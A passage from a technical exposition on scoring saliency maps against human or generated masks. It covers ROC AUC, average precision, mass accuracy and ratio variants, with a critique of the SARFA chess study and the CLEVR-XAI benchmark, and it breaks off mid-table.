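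The chance level remains 0.5, because a map that is random everywhere still orders half of the pairs correctly. But 0.5 is a poor baseline if a method can score far higher just by avoiding the blank area. Eye-movement researchers have a similar problem with photographs in which people mostly look at the centre, and they compensate for this position bias with a variant called shuffled AUC.

The most direct solution is to leave the easy features out of *U*, if there is a principled way to identify them. On a chessboard, for example, an evaluator can exclude the empty squares and compare pieces only with other pieces, but photographs rarely have such a clear boundary.

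### Precision-recall curves

Another remedy is to use precision, the share of flagged features that are important. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate. Neither quantity depends on how many unimportant features lie below the threshold, so the blank area doesn't raise the score.

Average precision summarizes the curve in one number. The evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each important feature, and averages the results. In the example, the important features are first, second and fifth. The precision is 1/1 at the first, 2/2 at the second and 3/5 at the third:

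average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.867

Adding the 90 blank features leaves this at 0.867, because they all rank below feature 5.

The main drawback of average precision is that its chance level is not fixed. For a uniform map, average precision equals the share of features that are important, which is 0.3 in the original example and 0.03 with the extra 90 features. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for the first input but well above it for the second. This makes averages over inputs with marked regions of different sizes harder to interpret.

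*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for testing saliency methods on artificial time series, computes the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves and can adjust both for the share of important time steps. In the package's example data, the pattern that identifies the class occupies 30 of the 100 time steps in each series, so an unadjusted precision-recall score of 0.3 would be no better than chance.

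A simple adjustment is to subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible improvement over it. This gives (0.867 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.81, for the ten-feature example and (0.867 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or 0.86, with 90 more features. The adjustment brings back some of the increase that average precision was supposed to prevent, but much less than a comparison with the blank area at full weight.

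Average precision also gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If feature 3, which is unimportant, has saliency 0.95 instead of 0.5, it moves from third place to first. This misorders two more pairs, which lowers the ROC AUC from 0.905 to 0.810. Average precision falls much further, from 0.867 to 0.589, because precision is lower at the first two important features. The extra weight can be an advantage, since viewers notice the brightest spots first, but it makes the score unstable when only a few features are important.

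Precision-recall curves don't solve the problem of maps that cover only part of the region. The map that highlights only feature 1 has an average precision of 0.533, because the other two important features are flagged only when the threshold reaches 0, where every feature is flagged and precision is 0.3. Adding the 90 blank features lowers the average precision to 0.353, while the ROC AUC stays at 0.667. The result also depends on how the software computes the area under the curve. A program that connects the points with straight lines gives 0.767 instead of 0.533 for the map without the blank features.

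Reporting both ROC AUC and average precision, along with the share of features in *I*, is reasonable. A high ROC AUC with a low average precision usually means that the method separates the region from an easy background but ranks other unimportant features above much of the region.

### SARFA, a saliency method for chess moves

*Explain Your Move* contains one of the clearest uses of ROC curves with human annotations. Gupta, Puri and colleagues (2019) wanted to show which pieces mattered to a move chosen by a chess program, mainly Stockfish 10. Stockfish 10 searches possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions with hand-designed rules rather than a neural network, so gradient methods don't work on it.

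SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution") removes one piece at a time, has the program re-evaluate the available moves, and compares the evaluations from before and after the removal. It considers only moves that are legal both with and without the piece, and it never removes a king, because the resulting position would be illegal.

Two methods from 2018 also alter part of the input and measure how the program's evaluations change. Greydanus and colleagues, working with Atari video games, blurred parts of the screen and squared the resulting change in the value of the situation or in the program's preferences over all moves. Iyer and colleagues subtracted the new evaluation of the chosen move from the old one. Gupta and colleagues applied both formulas to chess by removing pieces, and argue that both highlight too much. In their main example, White moves a bishop to b6, trapping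 Black's rook and queen, and a white knight protects the bishop. The white queen has no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so both methods highlight it.

SARFA avoids this by looking at how good the chosen move is relative to the others. Let *Q*(*a*) be the program's evaluation of move *a*, and *m* the move it chose. A formula called the softmax turns the evaluations into positive shares that add up to 1, and *m*'s share is:

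*p* = exp(*Q*(*m*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*a*)), with the sum over all moves

After removing a piece, the researchers calculate the new share *p*′ and the drop Δ*p* = *p* − *p*′. If the removal makes every move worse by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is 0. This property, which they call specificity, is why the white queen gets little saliency.

They also want to ignore pieces that mainly affect other moves, a property they call relevance. *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web page about the method by Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), illustrates this with a black pawn in the same position. Removing the pawn lowers the share of the bishop's move to b6, but only because another bishop move, to b4, becomes better.

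To detect this, SARFA calculates shares again with the chosen move left out. Let *r*(*a*) be the share of each other move before the removal and *r*′(*a*) its share afterwards. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

*D* = Σ *r*′(*a*) ln(*r*′(*a*)/*r*(*a*))

*K* = 1/(1 + *D*)

*K* is 1 if the removal leaves the other moves' relative shares alone, and approaches 0 as it changes them more. The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*:

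saliency = 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*)

A harmonic mean is low if either of its two parts is low, so a piece needs both specificity and relevance to score well.

Suppose there are three possible moves, and the chosen one has a share of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Removing a knight changes the shares to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Δ*p* is 0.6. The other two moves are still equal, so *K* is 1, and the knight's saliency is 0.75. Removing a pawn instead changes the shares to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Δ*p* is again 0.6, but one alternative now has a much larger share than the other, so *D* is about 0.32, *K* is about 0.76, and the pawn's saliency is 0.67.

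The relevance penalty is mild in this case. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *K*Δ*p* gives 2/(1 + *D* + 1/Δ*p*), so pieces with a smaller *D* + 1/Δ*p* rank higher, and ROC AUC depends only on that order. The 1/Δ*p* term is 10 for a piece with a Δ*p* of 0.1, but about 1.7 for the pawn, whose Δ*p* is 0.6. The pawn would therefore need a *D* above about 8.3 to rank below a piece with a Δ*p* of 0.1 and a perfectly relevant effect (*D* = 0).

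Rescaling the chess program's evaluations can change the order of the saliency values, although rescaling the finished saliency values can't. Chess programs may express an advantage in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn. With hundredths, the numbers are larger and the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to the best move, which changes Δ*p* and *D* by different amounts for different pieces.

### Testing the maps against chess experts

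Gupta and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200, roughly master level, marked the pieces important for playing that move. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it, so a piece that only one expert marked was in the same group as pieces that nobody marked.

The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed, which would indicate how high a score is realistic. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), a short description of the data, presents the marks as what experts "actually pay attention to", but the experts answered a slightly different question. A player may study a piece and then conclude that it is irrelevant.

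The researchers scaled each method's saliency values to between 0 and 1 and plotted ROC curves. SARFA outperformed both earlier methods, with a ROC AUC of 0.92. The text does not give AUCs for the other two.

The harmonic mean also did better than Δ*p* alone, *K* alone, and three other ways of combining them: the average, the geometric mean and the smaller of the two. *K* alone is a weak baseline, because a piece whose removal changes nothing has a *K* of 1 and goes to the top of the ranking. The comparison with Δ*p* alone is more informative because it isolates what the relevance term adds. But the researchers used the same 100 puzzles for every comparison, so if they chose the harmonic mean after seeing the results, 0.92 is slightly inflated.

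Finally, they removed from each puzzle one random piece that the experts hadn't marked, and recalculated the maps. In a separate run, they removed a piece that SARFA had rated as non-salient. The ROC AUC was 0.92 both times. They take this as evidence that the maps are robust. It does rule out the maps getting much worse overall, but individual maps could have changed a lot without affecting the overall AUC.

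### What the score of 0.92 depends on

At least half of a chessboard's 64 squares are empty, but Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they counted empty squares as unimportant. They describe each method's output as a list of squares with a score for the piece on each, which suggests that they compared only pieces.

The answer could considerably change what the score means. Suppose a position has 24 pieces, four of them important, and 40 empty squares, and that every important piece has positive saliency and every empty square has 0. If the 0.92 covers only pieces, an important piece outranks an unimportant one 92 per cent of the time. If it covers all the squares, 40 of the 60 comparisons for each important piece are with empty squares and are automatically correct. A ROC AUC of 0.76 among the pieces would then be enough to reach 0.92, since (20 × 0.76 + 40)/60 = 0.92. Ranking the pieces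 at random would give 0.83.

Empty squares would affect the three methods differently if some saliency values were negative. Iyer and colleagues' formula gives a negative number whenever removing an enemy piece improves the chosen move's evaluation. Removing a piece usually does improve it, because the effect is like capturing the piece for nothing, so an enemy queen that is the target of a tactic could rank below an empty square. Taking absolute values would move the queen near the top. Gupta and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method, and their paper doesn't explain how they treated signs.

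The paper also doesn't specify whether the squares of all 100 puzzles were combined or the results for each puzzle were averaged. Combining the squares could favour SARFA, because its values depend on shares between 0 and 1, while the earlier methods can produce differences in the program's evaluations that are far larger in some positions than in others. Scaling each puzzle's values separately would reduce this advantage, but scaling all the puzzles together would not.

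These gaps don't overturn the result that SARFA agreed with the experts best. But they make it risky to compare SARFA's 0.92 with a ROC AUC from another benchmark, or to read the 0.92 as the chance that SARFA ranks an important piece above an unimportant one.

### Whether the maps help players

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped people solve puzzles. They gave players rated between 1600 and 2000 a set of puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800, either without a map or with one from one of the three methods.

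| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 52.95 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 37.48% | 60.23 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 59.51% | 59.75 seconds |

These figures are from the 2019 version of the paper. The researchers observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They described Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, which fits the difference of about three percentage points.

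The paper's introduction claims that SARFA reduces solving time by 31 per cent "over existing approaches". The table shows a reduction of that size only when SARFA is compared with no saliency map. Compared with the faster of the two earlier methods, the reduction is 11 per cent.

The size of the study is unclear. The 2019 version describes 15 players and ten puzzles, while Puri and colleagues describe 40 players and 15 puzzles. If each player answered every puzzle once, with the four conditions equally common, the smaller study has about 37 answers per condition. The standard error of the 16-point difference between SARFA and no map is then about 11 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The larger study has 150 answers per condition and a standard error of about 5.5 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. Both estimates treat answers as independent,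 which probably understates the standard error because each player gave several answers.

Even a large effect would mainly show that the maps are good hints, because each map explains the correct move and so shows which pieces are involved in the solution. A map drawn by a chess teacher who had never used Stockfish would help in the same way.

### What agreement with experts says about Stockfish

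SARFA calculates its maps from Stockfish's evaluations, so the maps contain information about the program. If a knight has high saliency, removing it reduced Stockfish's relative preference for the chosen move. The pieces with this effect are mostly the ones strong players name as important, and an edge detector could not have achieved that agreement by tracing outlines.

But much of the agreement may come from the puzzles. If a position's single correct move works only because a knight protects the bishop, any competent player or program will judge the move worse without the knight, so the same map could describe Stockfish, a different program or a grandmaster. Gupta and colleagues also produced maps for LeelaZero, a neural-network program, and found that these too highlighted the pieces relevant to the move. The two programs work very differently, but they can get similar maps because they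 are analysing the same tactic.

High agreement also doesn't show that Stockfish has concepts such as a pin or a trap. The experts may mark a knight because they recognize a pattern, while the program finds the same move by searching through continuations, and removing the knight affects both the pattern and the search.

SARFA's relevance term can lower the saliency of a piece that affects the program's choice of move. Suppose that removing the black pawn made the bishop's move to b4 better than the one to b6. Stockfish would then play a different move, so its choice depends on the pawn. SARFA lowers the pawn's saliency anyway, because experts wouldn't mention the pawn when explaining why the move to b6 is good. The resulting map may be more useful to a chess student, but it leaves out information for someone who wants to know what the program's choice depends on. Lowering the pawn's saliency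 still raises the ROC AUC.

If either of two pieces is enough to protect a square, removing them one at a time may give both low saliency, for the same reason as with the cow's head and body. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that treating pieces independently can produce incorrect maps, and that SARFA can't highlight an empty square or an open file, although these are often the reason a move works. The experts marked only pieces, so the test couldn't detect this second failure.

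The altered positions may also be unusual for the program. Spinnato (2025) notes that removing a piece isn't a legal move in chess, though players have long analysed positions by imagining them without certain pieces. Stockfish can evaluate such a position, but its evaluation may depend on tactics that the removal created.

This kind of test works worst when Stockfish plays a move for a reason the experts missed, perhaps because the reason depends on a piece that becomes relevant ten moves later. An accurate map would highlight that piece and get a lower score for it. Puzzles with one known solution contain few such moves, but people who study a strong chess program are often looking for them.

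## Mass accuracy and the important-to-unimportant mass ratio

Mass-based scores add up the saliency in each region, so unlike ROC AUC they depend on how much saliency each feature has. This makes them sensitive to single extreme values and to transformations, such as squaring, that do not change the ranking.

### Three scores from two sums

Let *M*(*I*) be the saliency summed over the important region and *M*(*U*) the saliency summed over the unimportant region, and assume for now that no value is negative. Then:

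mass accuracy = *M*(*I*) / (*M*(*I*) + *M*(*U*))

mass ratio *r* = *M*(*I*) / *M*(*U*)

mean-saliency ratio = (*M*(*I*) / features in *I*) / (*M*(*U*) / features in *U*)

In the ten-feature example, *M*(*I*) is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7, and *M*(*U*) is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. The mass accuracy is 1.7/2.7 = 0.630, and the mass ratio is 1.7/1.0 = 1.7. The mean saliency is 0.567 for important features and 0.143 for unimportant ones, so the mean-saliency ratio is 3.97.

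Mass accuracy and the mass ratio contain the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by *M*(*U*) gives:

mass accuracy = *r* / (1 + *r*)

This is how odds convert to a probability, so the mass ratio is the odds form of mass accuracy. When one rises, so does the other, and they always put single maps in the same order. But they space the maps differently:

| Mass ratio | 0.25 | 1 | 1.7 | 9 | 99 |
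|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The conversion works only if both scores cover the same features. When features 3 and 4 are in the ignored group, the mass ratio is 1.7/0.2 = 8.5. This converts to a mass accuracy of 0.89, which is the value calculated without those two features, rather than the 0.63 calculated over the whole input.

The mean-saliency ratio is the mass ratio multiplied by the number of unimportant features per important feature, which is 7/3 here. This multiplier is constant for one input with a fixed mask, so all three scores rank saliency methods the same way. Across inputs with regions of different sizes, the mean-saliency ratio can rank them differently from the other two scores.

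### One formula under several names

Arras and colleagues introduced the name "relevance mass accuracy" for their CLEVR-XAI benchmark. The same formula is called the energy-based pointing game, which *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) credits to Score-CAM, a class-activation method that doesn't use gradients. The evaluator adds up the saliency inside an object's bounding box and divides it by the map's total. Unlike the ordinary pointing game, this counts all the "energy" in the map.

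*SS-CAM* applied the test to six class-activation methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On the VGG-16 network, every method put between 39.7 and 40.3 per cent of its saliency inside the box, a mass ratio of about 0.67. One of the two new methods came first on VGG-16 by about a tenth of a percentage point, but last on SqueezeNet by about two points.

Two papers use mass accuracy under other names. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) calls it "all saliency precision". *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) reports a "background fraction", which is 1 minus mass accuracy when the mask outlines the object.

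Mass accuracy is a share of a map's total saliency, so an evaluator can compute it for several regions of the same map. Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, pasted a ball into every cat picture in a set of cat and dog photographs, and trained networks with and without the balls. On pictures with balls, the networks trained without them had 0.7 to 0.9 of their saliency on the cat and at most about 0.1 on the ball. For the networks trained with balls, the cat's share fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, and the ball's rose to as much as 0.8. To allow for blurry maps, the researchers enlarged the ball's box by half, which can only raise the ball's share.

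### Uses of the mean-saliency ratio

Kibria and Lafond also report a mean-saliency ratio for photographs of birds with up to 15 marked body parts, such as the beak and tail. They divide the average saliency in small circles around these parts by the average saliency on the rest of the bird. The ratio excludes the background, so a method can't score well just by finding the bird.

They used the ratio to compare two versions of an image classifier. One was first trained to classify birds and the other to write captions for the pictures, before both were given the same classification training. With a saliency method that combines attention weights and gradients, the average ratio was 1.13 for the first version and 1.22 for the second. With a method that uses only attention weights, the averages were 1.10 and 1.11. On average, the maps favour the marked parts only slightly, and the ratio varied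 much more from picture to picture, with standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.43.

The background fractions for the same maps were between 0.56 and 0.69, so most of the saliency fell outside the bird. The ratio can still be above 1 because it only compares one part of the bird with another.

Arav, Wittich and Rottensteiner (2024), in *Evaluating saliency scores in point clouds of natural environments*, use the same kind of ratio for a different purpose. They look for unusual landforms in laser scans, where saliency means how much a spot stands out from the surrounding terrain. Their neural network predicts the middle of a small block of terrain from its outer shell, and the prediction error is the saliency. They hand-picked regions that should stand out, such as sinkholes and gullies, and regions that shouldn't, and left the rest of each scan unlabeled.

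In the regions used for tuning, the ratio was 2.2 to 2.5 for a stretch of the Dead Sea coast, about the same for a riverbed, and 1.12 to 1.19 for a cave. Arav and colleagues counted any ratio above 1 as success, but their significance test did not distinguish the two kinds of region. A ratio of averages doesn't show how much the individual values overlap. A few high values can make the average saliency of important features twice that of unimportant ones, even when most of the important features rank no higher than the background.

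### What changes the scores

The table shows how several changes to the ten-feature example affect the mass-based scores and ROC AUC.

| Change | Mass accuracy | Mass ratio | Mean-saliency ratio | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 1.70 | 3.97 | 0.905 |
| Square every value | 0.771 | 3.36 | 7.84 | 0.905 |
| Add 0.1 to every value | 0.541 | 1.18 | 2.75 | 0.905 |
| Raise feature 3 from 0.5 to 10 | 0.139 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.810 |
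| Put all the saliency on feature 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined | 0.667 |
| Add 90 unimportant features at 0.01 | 0.472 | 0.89 | 28.9 | 0.993 |

Multiplying every value by 100 has no effect on any of these scores, because both sums grow by the same factor.

Squaring the saliency values widens the gap between high and low values. The most salient feature in the example is important, so the important region's share of the mass grows. Raising the values to the fourth power gives a mass accuracy of 0.917, and the score approaches 1 as the power increases. If the most salient feature were unimportant, the score would approach 0 instead. In the limit, mass accuracy is equivalent to the pointing game.

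Some evaluations square saliency values when they pool colour channels. Schaaf and colleagues summed the squares of the three channels to get one value per pixel. They needed this step for integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not for the two class-activation methods, which already produce one value per pixel. Their comparison of mass accuracy between methods therefore mixes squared and unsquared values.

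**Adding a constant** to the heatmap raises the saliency of all ten features equally, and seven of them are unimportant. As the constant grows, mass accuracy approaches 0.3, the important region's share of the features, and the mean-saliency ratio approaches 1.

Background saliency of this kind may partly explain the low ratios in the cave, which Arav and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the surface. If rough rock is hard to predict everywhere, the error is high in both important and unimportant regions, and the ratio falls even when the difference in error between them stays the same.

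Evaluators can remove uniform background saliency with min-max normalization, which subtracts the smallest value from every feature's value and then divides by the largest result. Faruqui and Dubey do this before scoring their maps. But a single feature with an unusually low value is enough to leave most of the background in place.

### Spikes and concentrated maps

Raising feature 3's saliency to 10 lowers ROC AUC by the same amount as raising it to 0.95 did, because the feature ranks first either way. Mass accuracy falls much further, because this one unimportant feature now has 10 of the map's 12.2 units of saliency.

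Whether the score should fall that far depends on what the saliency values represent. If they are supposed to add up to the model's output, a value of 10 means that feature 3 accounts for most of the output, and a severe penalty is fair. If the spike is an artefact of one unstable gradient, the rest of the map may still be informative. Capping all values at 1 would raise the mass accuracy to 0.531, but the evaluator would have to justify the cap.

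A spike on an important feature raises mass accuracy. If feature 1 has saliency 10 instead of 0.9, mass accuracy rises to 0.915, although features 3 and 4 still outrank feature 5. A map with all its saliency on one important feature gets a perfect 1, like the map that shows only the cow's head.

In Faruqui and Dubey's experiment, mass accuracy rose while another measure of agreement got worse. They trained networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormal areas. During training, they penalized the networks when the more salient half of a Grad-CAM map fell outside the boxes, and tried four weights for the penalty.

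As the weight increased, average mass accuracy rose. But the share of the more salient half that lay inside the boxes fell, and so did the proportion of boxes that contained a noticeable part of that half. The fall in the share is surprising because the penalty was defined as 1 minus that share. Faruqui and Dubey conclude that the saliency became more concentrated.

A change to the ten-feature example shows how this can happen. Raising feature 1 from 0.9 to 5 and lowering feature 5 from 0.2 to 0.05 increases mass accuracy from 0.630 to 0.850, but only two of the five most salient features are now important, down from three. Mass accuracy rises because feature 1 now holds most of the total saliency, while the top half still includes five features, however small their values.

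### Averaging several maps of the same input

Noisy saliency maps often improve when researchers average several of them. ROC AUC can reward this, but mass accuracy mostly can't.

Suppose an input has two important and two unimportant features. One network's map has saliency 0.3 on each important feature, and 0.4 and 0 on the unimportant ones. A second network's map is the same except that the 0.4 and the 0 are swapped. Each map has a mass accuracy of 0.6 and a ROC AUC of 0.5. The average of the two maps has 0.3 on each important feature and 0.2 on each unimportant one. Its ROC AUC is 1, but its mass accuracy is still 0.6.

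Averaging spreads stray saliency over more features without removing any of it. If no values are negative, the mass accuracy of an averaged map is the average of the original maps' mass accuracies, weighted by each map's total saliency, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

This may explain a result in Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They simulated voltage recordings with disturbances such as spikes and sags, so they knew which time steps were disturbed. Their saliency method hid a short window of the recording and measured the change in the predicted probability. They averaged the maps of five networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data.

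For the seven types of disturbance that don't cover most of the recording, the averaged map had lower mass accuracy than a single baseline network's map (0.147 compared with 0.173), but it was better at picking out the disturbed time steps. To measure this, the researchers selected as many of the most salient steps as there were disturbed ones and calculated the intersection over union of the two sets. This score, which increases with rank accuracy for any one map, was 0.30 for the averaged map and 0.26 for the single network's. An evaluator who reported only mass accuracy would have concluded that averaging made the maps worse.

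### More background

The 90 extra features in the last row of the table each have a saliency of 0.01, which would be invisible in a heatmap. Their total saliency is 0.9, nearly as much as that of all the original unimportant features. Adding them lowers the mass ratio from 1.70 to 0.89, so more than half of the map's saliency is now outside the important region.

The mean-saliency ratio rises from 3.97 to 28.9 because the average unimportant feature now has saliency 0.02 instead of 0.14. The same map scores much better on this ratio even though it scores much worse on the other ratio. ROC AUC also rises, as it did with 90 blank features.

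Both ratios are valid, but they measure different things. The mass ratio compares total saliency in each region, so a large area of weak saliency can outweigh a small area of strong saliency. The mean-saliency ratio compares the saliency of a typical feature in each region, and a large blank area inflates it, just as it inflates ROC AUC. A reported "saliency ratio" can't be interpreted unless the paper says whether it uses sums or averages.

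### Negative values

Mass accuracy is no longer a share of total saliency when a map contains negative values. If a map has +1 on an important feature and −0.5 on an unimportant one, the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the important region seems to have twice the saliency of the whole map. If the negative value is −1 instead, the total is zero and the score is undefined, and if the negative value is −2, the score is −1.

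Evaluators usually fix this by taking absolute values or setting negative values to zero. Chen and colleagues take absolute values, while Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) keep only the positive part in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. For the map with +1 and −0.5, taking absolute values gives a mass accuracy of 0.667, and keeping only the positive part gives 1.

Neither taking absolute values nor keeping only the positive part always gives the higher score. If the important region contains +0.5 and −1 and the unimportant region contains +0.5, mass accuracy is 0.75 with absolute values and 0.5 with the positive part. Absolute values suit a mask that marks everything the output depends on, since evidence against a class also affects the output. Keeping the positive part is better if the mask marks only evidence for the predicted class.

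Min-max normalization also removes negative values, but it is a poor fix. Suppose the map with +1 and −0.5 has eight more unimportant features, all at zero. Normalization turns the −0.5 into 0 and each of the eight zeros into 0.33, so most of the saliency is now on those eight features. Mass accuracy is 0.27, compared with 0.667 for absolute values.

The choice matters most when an evaluator handles signs differently for different scores. Bykov and colleagues worked with networks whose weights are uncertain. For each image, a handwritten digit on a photographic background, they drew 100 versions of the network, made a map from each, and combined the maps pixel by pixel. Their "intersection" map takes the 5th percentile at each pixel, so a pixel is positive only if it supports the prediction in nearly all the networks. The "union" map takes the 95th percentile.

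With 100 separately trained networks, the results were:

| Map | Mass accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.9999 | 0.156 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.497 |
| Union | 0.774 | 0.877 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the intersection map covers little of the digit, but that whatever it marks as positive is almost certainly on the digit. The mass accuracy supports the second claim. Low coverage doesn't explain the ROC AUC of 0.156, because a map that highlights a small part of the digit and is zero everywhere else can't score below 0.5. A score of 0.156 means that most digit pixels ranked below the background.

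This is probably because the researchers filtered out negative values only for mass accuracy. If the networks disagree about a digit pixel, some give it strongly negative saliency, so its 5th percentile is far below zero and it ranks below background pixels, whose values are near zero. If the researchers had applied the same filter before computing ROC AUC, the intersection map would probably have scored a little above 0.5. The two columns show a real difference between covering the digit and avoiding the background, but filtering negative values for only one metric exaggerates it.

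### Averaging over inputs

The mass ratio and mass accuracy rank individual maps in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank methods differently. If a method has mass ratios of 1.7 and 99 on two images, its average ratio is 50.4. Its mass accuracies are 0.63 and 0.99, which average 0.81. A second method with a mass ratio of 9 on both images has a much lower average ratio but a higher average mass accuracy of 0.90.

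The average mass ratio mostly reflects the best map, because the ratio has no upper limit. In an extreme case, a method puts 99 per cent of its saliency in the important region of one image and 1 per cent in that of another. Its average mass accuracy is 0.5, but its mass ratios are 99 and about 0.01, which average 49.5. The average ratio makes the method look excellent even though it failed on one of the two images.

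Adding up the saliency of all the images before dividing avoids this problem, but images with more total saliency then count for more. If the first image has 1.7 units inside the region and 1 outside, and the second has 99 inside and 1 outside, the combined mass accuracy is 0.98. Dividing the second map by 100 doesn't change its own score, but lowers the combined mass accuracy to 0.73.

Averaging the mass accuracies of individual images is therefore the safest default. An evaluator who prefers ratios can report the median ratio, which a few extreme maps can't dominate.

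### When a sum is zero

If a map has no saliency in the unimportant region, the mass ratio requires division by zero. Mass accuracy is 1 in this case, so the easiest solution is to report it instead.

Some researchers add a tiny number to the denominator, such as the 0.00000001 used by Kibria and Lafond. This has almost no effect on ordinary maps, but if the denominator is otherwise zero and the numerator is 1, the result is 100 million. One such map would dominate the average over thousands of images, so the average would depend almost entirely on the size of the added number. Anyone who uses this fix should check how many maps it affects, and either leave those out of the average or use the median.

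Mass accuracy is undefined (0/0) for a map that is zero everywhere. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced some maps like this, and they excluded those inputs from their analysis. That is reasonable if there are few of them, but excluding blank maps can inflate the score of a method that tends to produce them on difficult inputs. Scoring them as 0 instead treats a blank map as equal to one that highlights only the background.

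The spread of the scores can reveal such cases. In another of Bykov and colleagues' experiments, the intersection maps had an average mass accuracy of 0.783 and a standard deviation of 0.407. The largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.412, which occurs only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. So nearly all the maps must have scored close to 0 or close to 1, with roughly a fifth of them near 0. Some of those may have had no positive saliency. Reporting the number of blank maps next to the average would show whether any did.

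## Rank and mass scores on the same maps: the CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Rank scores and mass scores can disagree about a map, but invented examples can't show how often they disagree about maps from real saliency methods. In one of the most detailed comparisons, the CLEVR-XAI study (published in 2020 and revised in 2021), Arras and colleagues used rank accuracy and mass accuracy to compare ten saliency methods on one neural network.

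### Scenes and questions

CLEVR is a collection of computer-drawn scenes and questions about them, built to test visual reasoning. Each scene has three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. An object is large or small and has one of three shapes, eight colours and two materials. Positions are random, so objects often partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues used the CLEVR software to generate 10,000 new scenes and two sets of questions.

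The 39,761 simple questions ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The 100,000 complex questions can also involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations. About a third of them ask for an attribute and a quarter ask for a count.

The questions in CLEVR-XAI make it a harder test of saliency maps than ordinary image classification. When a photograph has one large object in the middle, a method can score well by highlighting whatever is there. In CLEVR-XAI, two questions about the same scene can have different targets, so a good map has to change with the question. The targets are also small, and the object in a simple question covers an average of 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

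### Deriving masks from the questions

The CLEVR software stores each question as a program, a sequence of steps that leads to the answer. For the question about the tiny cyan sphere, the program starts with all the objects, keeps those that are small, cyan and spherical, checks that only one is left, and returns its material. The program therefore identifies the target without a human annotator.

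Arras and colleagues located the target's pixels by rendering every scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object. The mask for a simple question covers the visible part of the target. A second mask covers all the objects in the scene, so it tests only whether a method highlights objects rather than the background.

Complex questions need several masks because people can reasonably disagree about which objects matter. One program in the benchmark selects the shiny objects, then the only sphere among them, and then the other objects of the same size as that sphere. Arras and colleagues made three masks for such questions:

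- The "unique" mask contains only objects that the question singles out, in this case a small brown sphere.
- The "unique first-non-empty" mask adds the last set of objects that the program found before answering. Here these are three other small objects.
- The "union" mask adds the objects from every other step except the first. In this case it brings in a large shiny cylinder.

These masks contain 2.0, 2.5 and 4.8 objects on average, in scenes with an average of 6.5.

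The cylinder is neither a sphere nor small, but a model has to process it to exclude it when locating the shiny sphere, so the model's output may depend on the cylinder. A neural network also doesn't have to follow the program's steps. Each mask reflects one way to work out the answer, and the network may use another.

*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) had already used CLEVR's programs for a mass-based score. It added up a model's attention inside the boxes around the objects that each program step returned. For models whose reasoning didn't follow the program, it used the highest-scoring attention map at each step, which favours models with many maps. CLEVR-XAI avoids this by using one map per answer.

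### The network and the saliency methods

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, a fairly simple model that was among the best on CLEVR. Four convolutional layers reduce the image to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and a separate part of the network encodes the question. The network processes every pair of cells together with the question, adds up the results and outputs one of 28 answers. It correctly answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones.

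The ten saliency methods include plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The other five are variations on these:

- Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- VarGrad computes the variance of those gradients instead of their average.
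- Deconvnet discards negative values on the way back through the network, as Guided Backpropagation does, but ignores which neurons were active.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

The results also list Excitation Backprop separately, although it is equivalent to one configuration of LRP.

### Results for simple questions

Arras and colleagues scored only maps for correct answers, because a map that accurately shows the source of a wrong answer can get the worst possible score. In one example, the network answered that a yellow ball was brown, apparently basing its answer on a brown cylinder nearby, and all the maps had a mass accuracy of 0.

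For correct answers, the average scores against the target object were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 (0.17) | 0.72 (0.15) |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.69 (0.18) |
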